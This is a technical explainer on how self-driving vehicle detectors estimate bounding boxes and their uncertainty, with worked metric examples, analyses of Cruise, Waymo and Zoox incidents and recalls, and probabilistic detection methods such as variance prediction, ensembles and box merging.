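# Spatial uncertainty in object detection for self-driving vehicles: incomplete bounding boxes, their hazards and how detectors are assessed

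## How a self-driving vehicle turns sensor data into boxes

Object detection is the task of identifying and locating objects in camera images or other sensor data. A self-driving vehicle needs these locations in metres, and its software usually represents each object with a bounding box, which is a rectangle in the image or a cuboid in space that marks the object's position and extent. The planning software then steers the vehicle around the boxes. If a box is too short, too narrow or too far away, part of the truck or pedestrian lies outside it, in space that the planning software may treat as free. This can happen even when the detector found the object and classified it correctly. Spatial uncertainty is uncertainty about an object's position, size and orientation, as distinct from uncertainty about its class or whether it exists.

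### From one frame to a plan

Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded *nuScenes*, now a standard test dataset, by driving two small electric cars through Boston and Singapore. Each car carried six cameras, five radars and a lidar, a spinning laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever its beams hit. The lidar turned twenty times a second and returned up to 1.4 million points per second, so each turn produced a "point cloud" of at most 70,000 points for the whole surroundings. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo's summary of its own engineering choices, lidar supplies the geometry, cameras supply colour and meaning, and radar measures velocity and works through rain and fog.

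One frame, meaning the images and points from a single moment, goes first to the detector, a neural network. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) divides the detector into a base network, a detection head and a post-processing stage. The base network turns the frame into feature maps, grids of numbers that summarise what lies at each location. The detection head turns these features into candidate boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. In CenterPoint, a lidar detector that many researchers use as a reference, the network marks likely object centres on a map of the scene from above, then estimates each object's dimensions, heading and velocity from the features at its centre.

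The detection head tends to propose several boxes for one object. Non-maximum suppression usually removes the duplicates. It keeps the most confident box, deletes the others that overlap it strongly, and repeats this with the most confident box left. Some systems use the distance between box centres instead of overlap. Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026), in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, treat two vehicle boxes of the same class as duplicates if their centres lie within 2 metres of each other, but use half a metre for pedestrians, who can stand closer together than cars can park.

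The tracker then links the boxes of successive frames into tracks. Deniz and Koçyiğit use a very simple tracker, which extends each track with the nearest unassigned detection of the same class and drops the track after a gap of more than two labelled frames (roughly a second). It computes velocity from the displacement between frames. A motion prediction module extends the tracks into the future, the planner chooses a trajectory that keeps clear of the present and predicted boxes, and a controller converts that trajectory into steering and braking.

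Engineers like this modular arrangement because each part has a clear task and its failures are fairly easy to locate. However, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the planner may work on abstractions that discard information the sensors captured. A box is one such abstraction. If the detector underestimates an obstacle's extent, the planner cannot reliably avoid the obstacle unless it drives so cautiously everywhere that performance suffers (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*).

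### Seven numbers and two projections

The nuScenes annotators describe each object with seven numbers: the x, y and z coordinates of its centre, its width, length and height, and its yaw angle, which is the horizontal direction it faces. They don't record tilt, so every box is upright.

Most of the geometry in this field happens in one of two flattened versions of the scene. The bird's-eye view drops the height and leaves a rotated rectangle on the ground plane, which is the plane in which a vehicle steers. The perspective view is the image plane as seen from the ego vehicle, the self-driving vehicle from whose position the software judges the scene. A point x metres to the side, y metres up or down and z metres ahead lands in the image at

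(f · x / z, f · y / z),

where f is the focal length of the camera. Projecting the eight corners of the cuboid and taking the smallest and largest coordinates gives an upright rectangle in the image.

Because of the division by z, a large error in distance can make only a small difference in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the rear of a car 2 metres wide covers 100 pixels at a distance of 20 metres and 95 pixels at 21 metres, so an error of one metre changes the width by only five pixels. Deniz and Koçyiğit use this to pair boxes from two different detectors, because boxes that lie metres apart along the line of sight still overlap in the image.

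Enclosure means that the predicted box contains all of the true box, the annotated box that researchers compare it with. A prediction can enclose the true box in the perspective view (the camera image) but not in the bird's-eye view (the ground seen from above), or the reverse. For example, if the predicted box for a truck is too far away but also too large, its rectangle in the image can completely enclose the truck's, while on the ground the truck's rear end sticks out of the box towards the self-driving vehicle. Liao and colleagues therefore test enclosure in the perspective view and distance in the bird's-eye view.

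### Scoring a box against the true one

The most common measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area (or volume) they share divided by the total area (or volume) they cover. Suppose a car occupies 4 by 2 metres on the ground, and the predicted box has the right size and heading but lies 0.8 metres too far forward, away from the ego vehicle. The two rectangles share 3.2 × 2 = 6.4 square metres and together cover 8 + 8 − 6.4 = 9.6 square metres, so the IoU is 6.4 / 9.6, or about 0.67. The IoU would be the same if the box were 0.8 metres too close to the ego vehicle, which is one reason why IoU is a poor guide to safety.

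To count correct detections, an evaluator first matches each prediction to a true box. In the classical scheme, a prediction is a true positive if it has the right class and its IoU with a true box exceeds a threshold; otherwise it is a false positive. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (Hall, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018) gives 0.5 as the typical threshold, while the older driving benchmark KITTI uses 0.7 for cars. The car above is therefore a true positive at the 0.5 threshold but a false positive at 0.7.

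nuScenes drops IoU at this step and matches by the distance between centres on the ground. Small objects were part of the reason. The average pedestrian box in the dataset measures about 0.7 by 0.7 metres, so a prediction three quarters of a metre off to one side has an IoU of zero, no better than a prediction on the wrong side of the street. When Caesar and colleagues scored camera-based detectors by IoU, pedestrians and bicycles came out at zero, and no ranking was possible.

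Average precision (AP) summarises the matches. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a true box, and recall is the share of true boxes that have a match. Lowering the confidence a prediction needs to count raises recall and usually reduces precision, and AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the classes and, in nuScenes, also over four distance thresholds (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres). The car that is 0.8 metres off counts as a match at three of them. Hall and colleagues instead reserve the name mAP for an average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

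The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) adds a measure of how good the matched boxes are. It uses five average errors, all of them computed on matches within 2 metres: translation (the distance between centres, in metres), scale, orientation, velocity and attributes, such as whether a person is sitting or standing. The formula is

NDS = [5 · mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))] / 10,

with the sum running over the five errors. For CenterPoint, Deniz and Koçyiğit report an mAP of 0.596 and errors of 0.292, 0.255, 0.302, 0.259 and 0.194. The mAP contributes 2.98 and the errors 3.698, which makes an NDS of 0.668.

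Little of this score depends on the extent of the box. The scale error isolates size, because it is 1 minus the IoU of the predicted and true boxes after aligning their centres and headings. A box with the right centre but half the true length still counts as a perfect match at all four distances. If every box in a test were like that, the scale error would be 0.5, and the final score would be only 0.05 lower than with boxes of perfect size.

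### Missed, false, misnamed, misplaced

A detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there, give an object the wrong class, or classify it correctly but get its position or extent wrong. Only the last of these is a spatial error in the sense used here. *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for diagnosing detectors, uses a similar list with extra categories for duplicates and for boxes that are wrong in both class and location. Which error matters most depends on the application. *TIDE* gives tumour detection as an example where class matters more than location, because a doctor can correct the location by hand. Nobody can do that for a self-driving vehicle at speed, and for avoiding a collision, knowing where the rear end of a truck or bus is matters much more than knowing which of the two it is.

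In practice the categories overlap. A box placed too badly to meet the matching threshold counts as a false object, and the real object then counts as missed. The label on an error also does not identify its cause. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) examined why detectors miss objects and found that the errors TIDE labels as localisation errors came mostly from the part of the detector that assigns classes.

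An experiment can separate finding objects from measuring them. Deniz and Koçyiğit built a system with no 3D training, in which an image model marks every instance of a word such as "truck" in the camera pictures and simple rules fit a box to the lidar points inside each marked region. It scored an mAP of 0.298 and an NDS of 0.348. They then kept every detection, with its class and confidence, but used CenterPoint's box wherever both systems had found the same object. The mAP rose to 0.413 and the NDS to 0.555, while the average translation error fell from 63 to 38 centimetres. The original system had therefore found many objects but fitted their boxes poorly.

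### Why part of every box is a guess

Measuring an object is hard because no sensor on the vehicle records all of it. Lidar points land on the surfaces that face the scanner. The sensors record the rear doors of a truck straight ahead but none of its 7-metre length. A parked van hides part of a car behind it, and a bus beside the vehicle may extend from one camera's image into the next. The number of lidar points also falls with distance. In nuScenes, an annotated object 3 metres away contains up to 12,000 points, and one 80 metres away contains at most about 100. The annotators worked from the same recordings and labelled objects with as little as one lidar or radar point, so some of the ground-truth boxes are also uncertain.

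The detector has to infer the unseen part of an object from what it has learned about objects of that class. Deniz and Koçyiğit's system does this with an explicit rule. If the visible points span less than the typical length of the class, the software generally keeps the edge nearest the sensor and extends the box away from the sensor to the standard length: 4.62 metres for a car, 11 for a bus and 12.29 for a trailer. The position of the far edge is therefore assumed rather than measured. The rule works tolerably for cars, which resemble each other. Trailers vary more, and the system's average precision for them was 0.009, compared with 0.637 for pedestrians, though confusion over what to call a trailer may account for some of the difference.

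Trained networks have no such rule written into them, but judging by their scores, they seem to do something similar. In the 2019 comparison by Caesar and colleagues, a detector using a single camera image had a scale error of 0.26, slightly better than a lidar detector's 0.29, even though it placed objects much less accurately (an average translation error of 74 centimetres against 52). If size came mainly from measurement, the lidar detector should have had a much lower scale error. Scale error has changed little since then. CenterPoint's is 0.255, which means that its boxes overlap the true ones by only about three quarters on average, even after correcting for centre and heading.

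Another weakness of cameras is that they do not measure distance directly, so software must infer it from appearance. The errors grow with the object's distance and size, and are mostly along the line of sight, the direction in which a vehicle approaches whatever is in front of it.

Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty in such a prediction. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from the recording, as when a distant car has only a handful of lidar points on it or a camera image is taken at night. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from the limits of what the network has learned. Feng and colleagues give the example of a motorised tricycle, which is common in parts of Asia but very rare in Western Europe. A detector trained on European streets may have a sharp, well-lit view of one and still have little basis for estimating how far back it extends. More training examples would help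 with the tricycle, but they can't restore the distant car's missing lidar points. For that car, a detector can at most report a wide range of possible boxes. An ordinary detector reports neither kind of uncertainty. It outputs seven numbers for each box, which don't indicate whether the object was in full view or three quarters hidden.

### Boxes in end-to-end systems

End-to-end systems are now an alternative to the chain from detector to planner. Developers train each one as a single learned system, from sensor data to driving, with the quality of the driving as the final objective. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that take in raw sensor data and directly output steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Some end-to-end systems no longer use boxes.

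Many end-to-end models still produce boxes, however. Guan and colleagues distinguish models that use object detection only as an extra training task from models whose detected objects remain available while the vehicle drives. SparseDrive, a research model that Liao and colleagues use in their experiments, is trained on the sum of five losses, so errors in its boxes increase its training loss. The losses cover 3D detection, the map, the motion of other road users, the vehicle's own plan and depth.

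Waymo trains its model end to end but also has it output explicit objects. It uses these to check the vehicle's decisions as it drives, run simulations and grade the driving afterwards, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A separate onboard layer tests each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law before the vehicle follows it. Waymo's vice president of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar, a judgement that favours Waymo over its newer rivals. Nvidia's related in-car design runs a conventional stack beside a newer reasoning model, and an arbitration layer chooses between the two trajectories, according to the Japanese business publisher Nikkei's report on an industry summit (日経ビジネス電子版 Special, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート*, 2026). Where such a safety check relies on detected objects,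 a box that stops a metre short of a truck's real rear end leaves that metre out of the check.

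## How an uncovered part of an object leads to a collision

Whether an uncovered metre matters depends mostly on which side of the object it is on. Suppose a 10-metre-long truck is standing ahead of the ego vehicle, and the detector gets its size and heading right but its distance wrong by one metre. If the box is a metre too near, the truck and the box share 9 metres of length and together cover 11, so the IoU is 9/11, or about 0.82. The IoU is the same if the box is a metre too far away. The centres are a metre apart in both cases, so matching by centre distance, as nuScenes does, can't distinguish the two predictions either.

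A box that is too near only makes the vehicle stop a metre early. If the box is too far away, the rear metre of the truck sticks out into space that the planner may treat as free. Suppose the planner brakes at a steady 3 m/s² in order to stop half a metre short of the box. That stopping point lies half a metre inside the truck. When the vehicle's bumper reaches the truck, the vehicle still has half a metre of braking to do, so its speed is

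√(2 · 3 · 0.5) ≈ 1.7 m/s,

or about 6 km/h, if nothing has corrected the estimate by then.

More generally, let u be the depth of the uncovered part that faces the vehicle, b the buffer that the planner keeps from the box, and a the braking rate. The speed at contact is then √(2a(u − b)), and there is no contact if the buffer is at least as deep as the uncovered part. The contact speed does not depend on the vehicle's original speed. A vehicle that brakes from 100 km/h touches the truck at the same 1.7 m/s as one that brakes from 50 km/h, because both have almost stopped by then. Late, hard braking raises the contact speed somewhat, to 2.4 m/s at a braking rate of 6 m/s².

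The formula applies only when the planner plans a stop. If it plans a path past the object, the vehicle may not have slowed at all when it reaches the uncovered part. For example, a parked trailer might stick out half a metre beyond its box on the traffic side. If the planner leaves less than half a metre between the vehicle and the box, the corner of the vehicle hits the trailer at full driving speed. The uncovered tail of a truck crossing a junction is similarly dangerous, since the planned path may pass close behind the box.

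### When a worse score means a safer box

Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, criticise IoU using four predicted boxes for a pedestrian in a camera image. One box misses the pedestrian completely (IoU 0) and one matches the true box exactly (IoU 1). The third is a tight box with an IoU above 0.5, but it cuts off part of the pedestrian. The fourth is much larger and contains the whole pedestrian, but its IoU is below 0.5. An evaluator using the usual threshold of 0.5 would accept the third box and reject the fourth.

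The same result holds for realistic sizes. The average nuScenes pedestrian occupies about 0.7 by 0.7 metres on the ground. A box of that size shifted 20 centimetres to one side has an IoU of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and leaves a 20-centimetre-wide strip of the pedestrian uncovered. A box of 1.2 by 1.2 metres centred on the pedestrian has an IoU of only 0.49/1.44, or 0.34, but covers the whole pedestrian with a margin of 25 centimetres on every side.

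The large box is safer if, as Cheng and colleagues assume, the planner keeps no buffer, may use any space outside the boxes, and never enters a box. They define a pedestrian detection as safe if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled one. To fix boxes that fail this test, they enlarge every box by a fixed factor.

This definition has two gaps. It applies to rectangles in the image, so it does not specify the pedestrian's distance. It also sets no upper limit on size, so a box as wide as the street would count as safe. Such a box could make the vehicle brake for empty space, which endangers whoever is behind it.

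The robotaxi company Zoox had a problem with unnecessary braking. According to a chronology published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, a motorcycle ran into the back of a Zoox test vehicle in Las Vegas in April 2024. The vehicle's software had braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside while the motorcyclist was apparently trying to overtake. Zoox filed a recall in March 2025, acknowledging that its software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision", as NHTSA quoted it. Oversized boxes could cause such braking, though they are only one possible reason for it. A useful measure of danger therefore has to account for which side of the object is uncovered and by how much, as metrics that judge a box from the ego vehicle's position are meant to do.

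### What can correct the error in time

The truck calculation assumes that the box stays wrong until contact. In practice the vehicle scans the truck many more times before then. Braking to a stop from 54 km/h at 3 m/s² takes five seconds, and contact comes after about 4.4 of them. A lidar like the one on the nuScenes cars completes nearly 90 turns before contact, and more of its beams land on the rear of the truck as the distance shrinks.

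Even a late correction can prevent a collision. The detector might move the box to the right place only when the vehicle is 2 metres from the truck and travelling at 3.9 m/s. If the planner immediately raises the braking to 5 m/s², the vehicle stops half a metre short of the truck, or about 20 centimetres short if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. An error that appears only in a few distant frames is therefore almost harmless when the plan is to stop.

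The tracker can reduce the error further by combining frames. If the detector's distance errors were typically half a metre and independent between frames, averaging ten frames would reduce the typical error to 0.5/√10, or about 16 centimetres. The actual reduction is smaller because consecutive frames show the same truck from nearly the same angle in the same light, so whatever caused the error in one frame is usually still present in the next.

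Other sensors can help when more frames from the same sensor don't. Lidar or radar, for example, can reveal a distance error in a box that software has inferred from a camera image. Some vehicles also check whether anything occupies the space ahead, whether or not the detector has put a box there. This check doesn't require estimating a truck's length or even recognizing it as a truck.

The last protection is the buffer. In the truck example, a buffer of one metre would have covered the whole error. But the same buffer also has to cover other errors, such as imprecise braking and mistakes in the vehicle's estimate of its own position. A box that misses half a metre of the object leaves less room for these, and on a narrow street the buffer may be small to begin with.

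### What can make it worse

An error in a bounding box can also cause an error in estimated speed. Suppose a stationary truck is partly hidden, and the detector first estimates its length at 7 metres. Half a second later, more of the truck is visible and the estimate grows to 9 metres. The rear of the box stays in place, so its centre moves forward by 1 metre. A tracker that computes velocity from the displacement of the centre, without smoothing, would calculate that the truck is driving away at 2 m/s. Projecting that speed three seconds ahead would overestimate the free road behind the truck by 6 metres.

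Real trackers smooth their estimates, and radar can measure some velocities directly, so an error of this size should not last long. But an error in velocity can do more damage than one in position, because its effect grows with every second of prediction, whereas an initial position error of one metre stays at one metre.

Persistent bias is harder to remove because it recurs in every frame. For instance, the rule-based system described earlier gives a partly visible trailer a standard length. If the trailer is longer, the box omits its far end in every frame until the sensors detect that end, so averaging those frames does not make the box any longer.

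Two Waymo vehicles in Phoenix, Arizona, made the same error, although their problem was one of motion. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the neighbouring lane. A Waymo vehicle approached from behind and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), its software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of a towed vehicle that was not following in line behind the truck. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody, but their timing matters more than their severity for a safety analysis. Vehicles that run the same software can make the same mistake when they meet the same object, so an analyst can't treat the two failures as independent.

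### The bus with a hidden front section

On 23 March 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. The bus had two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise described the sequence in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). Its car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front section, and within a few seconds the bus began to slow down. Cruise's software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late.

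The collision happened at about 10 mph (16 km/h) and damaged the car's front fender but injured nobody, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. Cruise had introduced the faulty software in January, and it updated all 300 affected systems within two days of the collision. Cruise knew of no other collision from the same cause in more than a million driverless miles.

A wrong guess about the far end of an object is usually harmless to a vehicle following behind it. In this case, the rear section was in plain view and slowing down, but the software derived its movement from a guess about the front section, which the sensors could no longer detect.

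The contact speed also suggests how much larger an error in motion can become than an error in position. In the truck example, the uncovered part would have to be about 3.8 metres deep to cause contact at 10 mph. The average translation errors reported on nuScenes are well under a metre, even for a detector with a single camera.

Cruise attributed the collision to a prediction error. Its account doesn't show that the bounding box was the wrong size, and the rear section may have had an accurate box at impact.

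### The pedestrian whose position the software lost

On the evening of 2 October 2023, another Cruise vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the event from the vehicle's recorded data, and Cruise (2024) released the analysis with many passages blacked out. Koopman (2024) assembled the analysis's scattered timings into a single sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

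The vehicle's software first detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before the impact. It classified her correctly and tracked her as she crossed the vehicle's lane against the signal and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The human driver of a Nissan hit her there at about 35 km/h. The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility.

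Within a second of that collision, the software's tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent. She fell into the Cruise vehicle's lane about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The software last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the impact. By then it had also detected "occupied space" ahead, which triggered the brakes even though the software had not identified what was there. The brake command came 0.25 seconds before the impact and slowed the vehicle by only half a mile per hour, and it hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

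Exponent calculated that a brake command at the moment the pedestrian landed in the lane would have narrowly prevented contact. Koopman emphasises this finding, although his shorter article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), grants that readers might reasonably consider some delay unavoidable. A better criticism is that the software did not respond when the Nissan hit her two seconds earlier. Exponent suggested that even a response then might not have prevented the impact, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation.

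The vehicle's response to the impact depended on where the software placed the pedestrian. Just before the impact, she was so close that the vehicle itself blocked the lidar's view of all but one raised leg, bent out towards the neighbouring lane. The software recorded her position incorrectly and classified the frontal impact as a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. The vehicle was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from recognising this.

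The vehicle therefore stood still for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them, and the vehicle stopped only because its slipping wheels triggered a fault response.

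Of the publicly documented cases, this one comes closest to showing a spatial error with serious consequences. Exponent named the wrong position as a contributing factor but ruled out the intermittent classification as a cause of the dragging, because after a collision Cruise's software treated every unclassified object as it would a pedestrian. Neither this case nor the bus collision proves that a box was too small. The published analysis of the dragging documents an error of position, but it doesn't establish that a box enclosed only the woman's raised leg, and Cruise blacked out much of the material on perception.

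### What recall filings disclose about object extent

Waymo and Zoox issued at least eleven recalls between March 2025 and November 2026, including the one over hard braking. None of the public descriptions of these recalls attributes a collision to an error in the size or extent of a detected object.

Most of the recalls concern a different kind of problem. Waymo's vehicles moved off before a school bus had finished signalling (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), and Zoox's crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, 2025). Waymo recalled its software after a vehicle drove into a flooded road (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*) and again because vehicles drove at speed in freeway construction zones (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026), where they had failed to recognise ramp closure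 signs (Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, 2026). Zoox's software failed to detect heavy smoke at the scene of a fire (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026).

In November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls, days after California barred its vehicles from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles and were issued because vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

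In May 2025, Waymo reported 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). It attributed them either to how its software detected the object or to how the software then reacted. A detector might misjudge the extent of a thin chain across a driveway, but Waymo does not specify whether its software missed the chains, misplaced them, or detected them correctly and then responded badly.

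Zoox's NHTSA filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), describes an incident that, like the Cruise dragging case, involved difficulty tracking a person very close to the vehicle. In San Francisco, an e-scooter rider collided with a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox found that a vehicle standing still or moving at less than 0.5 m/s could lose track of a person lying at certain places next to it and drive off. The filing does not describe a bounding box that was too small.

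In the remaining filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox described an "inaccurately confident prediction". At more than 40 mph, its software could predict with too much confidence that a car creeping out of a driveway would continue into the lane, and plan a path accordingly. If the car stopped instead, the Zoox vehicle might be unable to avoid it. The fault was overconfidence about where the car would go, and Zoox did not mention the car's length or width.

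These filings are weak evidence that box errors rarely cause collisions. The form has fields for the defect and its cause, but none for the object's detected and actual dimensions. Waymo entered "NR" (not reported) as the cause of the barrier collisions, and the cause field is blank in its filings on flooding and construction zones and in Zoox's filing on smoke. Zoox filled in the field in May 2025, but largely restated the defect. If a company's detector drew boxes that left out the ends of trailers, the company could accurately describe the result as a problem of detection, prediction or response, and a reader could not tell from the form that the boxes were too short.

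If a box leaves a metre of a truck uncovered and the next frame corrects it, there is no collision and no reason for a recall. To estimate how often an uncovered part leads to a collision, an analyst would also need to know how often vehicles drive towards an uncovered part without colliding. The companies' own driving logs contain this information.

The logs can be detailed enough to settle individual cases. Exponent's investigators went through the Cruise vehicle's perception data frame by frame. But the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith complained in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise had concealed even the number of exterior camera views in the public version.

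## How detectors state their uncertainty about a box

A driving log can show afterwards that a box was too short, but to leave more room at the time, the planner would need an estimate of how far off each box might be. A probabilistic detector provides this estimate by outputting, with each box, a distribution over the box's position and size, and sometimes its heading. For example, it might give a length of 9 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Developers can obtain such a distribution in several ways, which differ in computing time, whether they require retraining and which errors they can reveal.

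### Predicting a variance with each number

The method that needs the least computation adds outputs to the last layer of an ordinary detector. For each box parameter, such as the length, the network outputs the mean μ and variance σ² of a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) instead of a single value. If the distribution is right, the true value lies within one standard deviation σ of the mean about 68% of the time.

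Nobody labels the training data with the correct σ. The network learns it through the training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. The usual loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood,

L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ² + ½ ln 2π,

where y is the annotated value. The first term penalises errors that are large compared with σ, and the second penalises a large σ. The third is a constant that has no effect on training, so many papers omit it.

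Suppose the predicted length is off by 0.5 metres. If σ is 0.1 metres, the loss is 12.5 − 2.3 + 0.9, or about 11.1. If σ is 0.5 metres, the loss is 0.73, and if σ is 2 metres, it is 1.64. The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error, and it rises much faster when σ is too small than when it is too large. The error for a particular car is unknown when the network predicts σ. But if predicted lengths for cars with few lidar points tend to be off by half a metre, a σ of about half a metre gives the lowest average loss for those cars.

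The network often outputs the logarithm of the variance, because any value of the logarithm corresponds to a positive variance. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) predict the log-variance for the centre and dimensions of 3D boxes, and restrict it to a fixed range to keep training stable.

*Gaussian YOLOv3* (Choi, Chun and colleagues, 2019) describes an influential early example, a camera detector based on YOLOv3. The original YOLOv3 divides an image into a grid and predicts three boxes per grid cell, each with four numbers for position and size. The new detector instead predicts a mean and a variance for each of these numbers. The change increased the computation per image by 0.04% and reduced the speed from 43.6 to 43.1 frames per second.

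Choi and colleagues then multiplied each detection's confidence score by one minus its average uncertainty, so that detections with uncertain boxes were more likely to fall below the threshold. On KITTI's validation images, false positives fell from 1,681 to 985, and true positives rose from 13,575 to 14,560. They credit part of the improvement to the loss, which gives less weight to noisy training examples.

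Averaging the uncertainties of a box's four edges and lowering its score to match discards information that a planner could use. A pedestrian half hidden behind a van, for example, may have one very uncertain edge and three precise ones. The average doesn't show which edge is uncertain, and the lower score makes the software more likely to drop the pedestrian altogether. It would be safer to keep the pedestrian and leave more room on the uncertain side.

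Giving less weight to noisy examples also weakens the correction to their predicted boxes. During training, each example shifts the predicted mean with a strength equal to the error divided by σ². For the half-metre error above, that is 50 if σ is 0.1 metres but only 0.125 if σ is 2 metres. Training can therefore reduce the loss on difficult objects by raising σ, without improving their boxes.

The factors that affect predicted variance depend on the sensor. Feng and colleagues compared a camera detector and a lidar detector on cars in KITTI. The lidar detector's box uncertainty rose with distance (a correlation of 0.55) but hardly with how much of the car was hidden (0.13). The camera detector's uncertainty rose with how much of the car was hidden (0.49) but hardly with distance (0.09). The camera detector drew its boxes in the image, so its uncertainty did not include the distance to the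 car.

The method's main weakness is that the network learns σ from the same examples as the box. σ mostly captures data uncertainty, such as the effect of sparse lidar points. Training does not force σ to be large for a kind of vehicle missing from the training data. According to *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), the stated uncertainties of an uncorrected 3D detector also become unreliable in conditions such as heavy rain or snow.

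### Running the detector several times

Many settings of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, could fit the training data about equally well. These settings may still produce different boxes for an unfamiliar object, and how much the boxes differ is a measure of model uncertainty.

To build a deep ensemble, developers train several networks of the same design, typically five, from different random starting weights, and run them all on every frame. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, usually run 10 to 50 times on each frame. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. If it stays on while the vehicle drives, each pass over the same frame gives slightly different boxes.

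Each run produces a list of boxes, and the software matches boxes from different lists that belong to the same object, usually by grouping those that overlap strongly. The standard method is then to average each group to get the final box and to use the covariance matrix of the group's coordinates as the box's uncertainty, according to *GroupEnsemble* (2026), which proposes a more efficient ensemble for one family of detectors. A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together.

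Suppose five networks estimate a truck's length at 8.2, 9.0, 9.4, 10.1 and 10.3 metres. The mean is 9.4 metres, and the variance of the estimates is 0.58, which represents model uncertainty. If each network also predicts a σ of 0.6 metres for its own estimate, the average predicted variance is 0.36, which represents data uncertainty. The two variances add up to 0.94, which gives a total σ of 0.97 metres.

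Grouping the boxes can hide the disagreement the method is meant to measure. If the boxes in this example differ only in the position of the truck's front end, the shortest and the longest have an IoU of 8.2/10.3, or 0.80. Feng and colleagues grouped boxes only if their IoU was at least 0.9. At that threshold, the software could split the five boxes into two groups and report two trucks, each with a smaller spread than the five boxes have together. An object that appears in only one run has no measurable spread.

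The five networks can also agree on a wrong box, because they all learn from the same data. If the data contain few long trailers, for example, all five may cut a long trailer short by about the same amount, which would make the spread small despite the large error.

The most common objection is computing time, which grows with the number of runs. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) identifies this as a limit on the practical use of both methods in real-time detection. A detector that Feng and colleagues tested processed about 2.5 frames per second with 10 dropout passes. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves more than 5 metres between frames.

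### Merging duplicate boxes

A single run already produces several boxes for most objects. Non-maximum suppression deletes all but one of them, along with whatever the others could add about the object's position. Harakeh, Smart and Waslander (2019), in *BayesOD*, merge the duplicates instead. Their software groups boxes that have an IoU of at least 0.5, treats each as a separate measurement of the same object, and gives precise measurements more weight:

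Σ = (Σ₁⁻¹ + … + Σₘ⁻¹)⁻¹ and μ = Σ (Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ + … + Σₘ⁻¹μₘ),

where μᵢ and Σᵢ are the mean and covariance matrix of the i-th box in a group of m.

For a one-dimensional example, suppose three duplicate boxes place the rear of a truck at 20.0, 20.6 and 21.0 metres, with σ values of 0.5, 1 and 1 metre. Their weights are 1/σ², or 4, 1 and 1. The merged estimate is their weighted average, 20.27 metres, with a σ of 1/√6, or 0.41 metres. Non-maximum suppression would have kept the box with the highest class confidence, which could have been the one at 21.0 metres.

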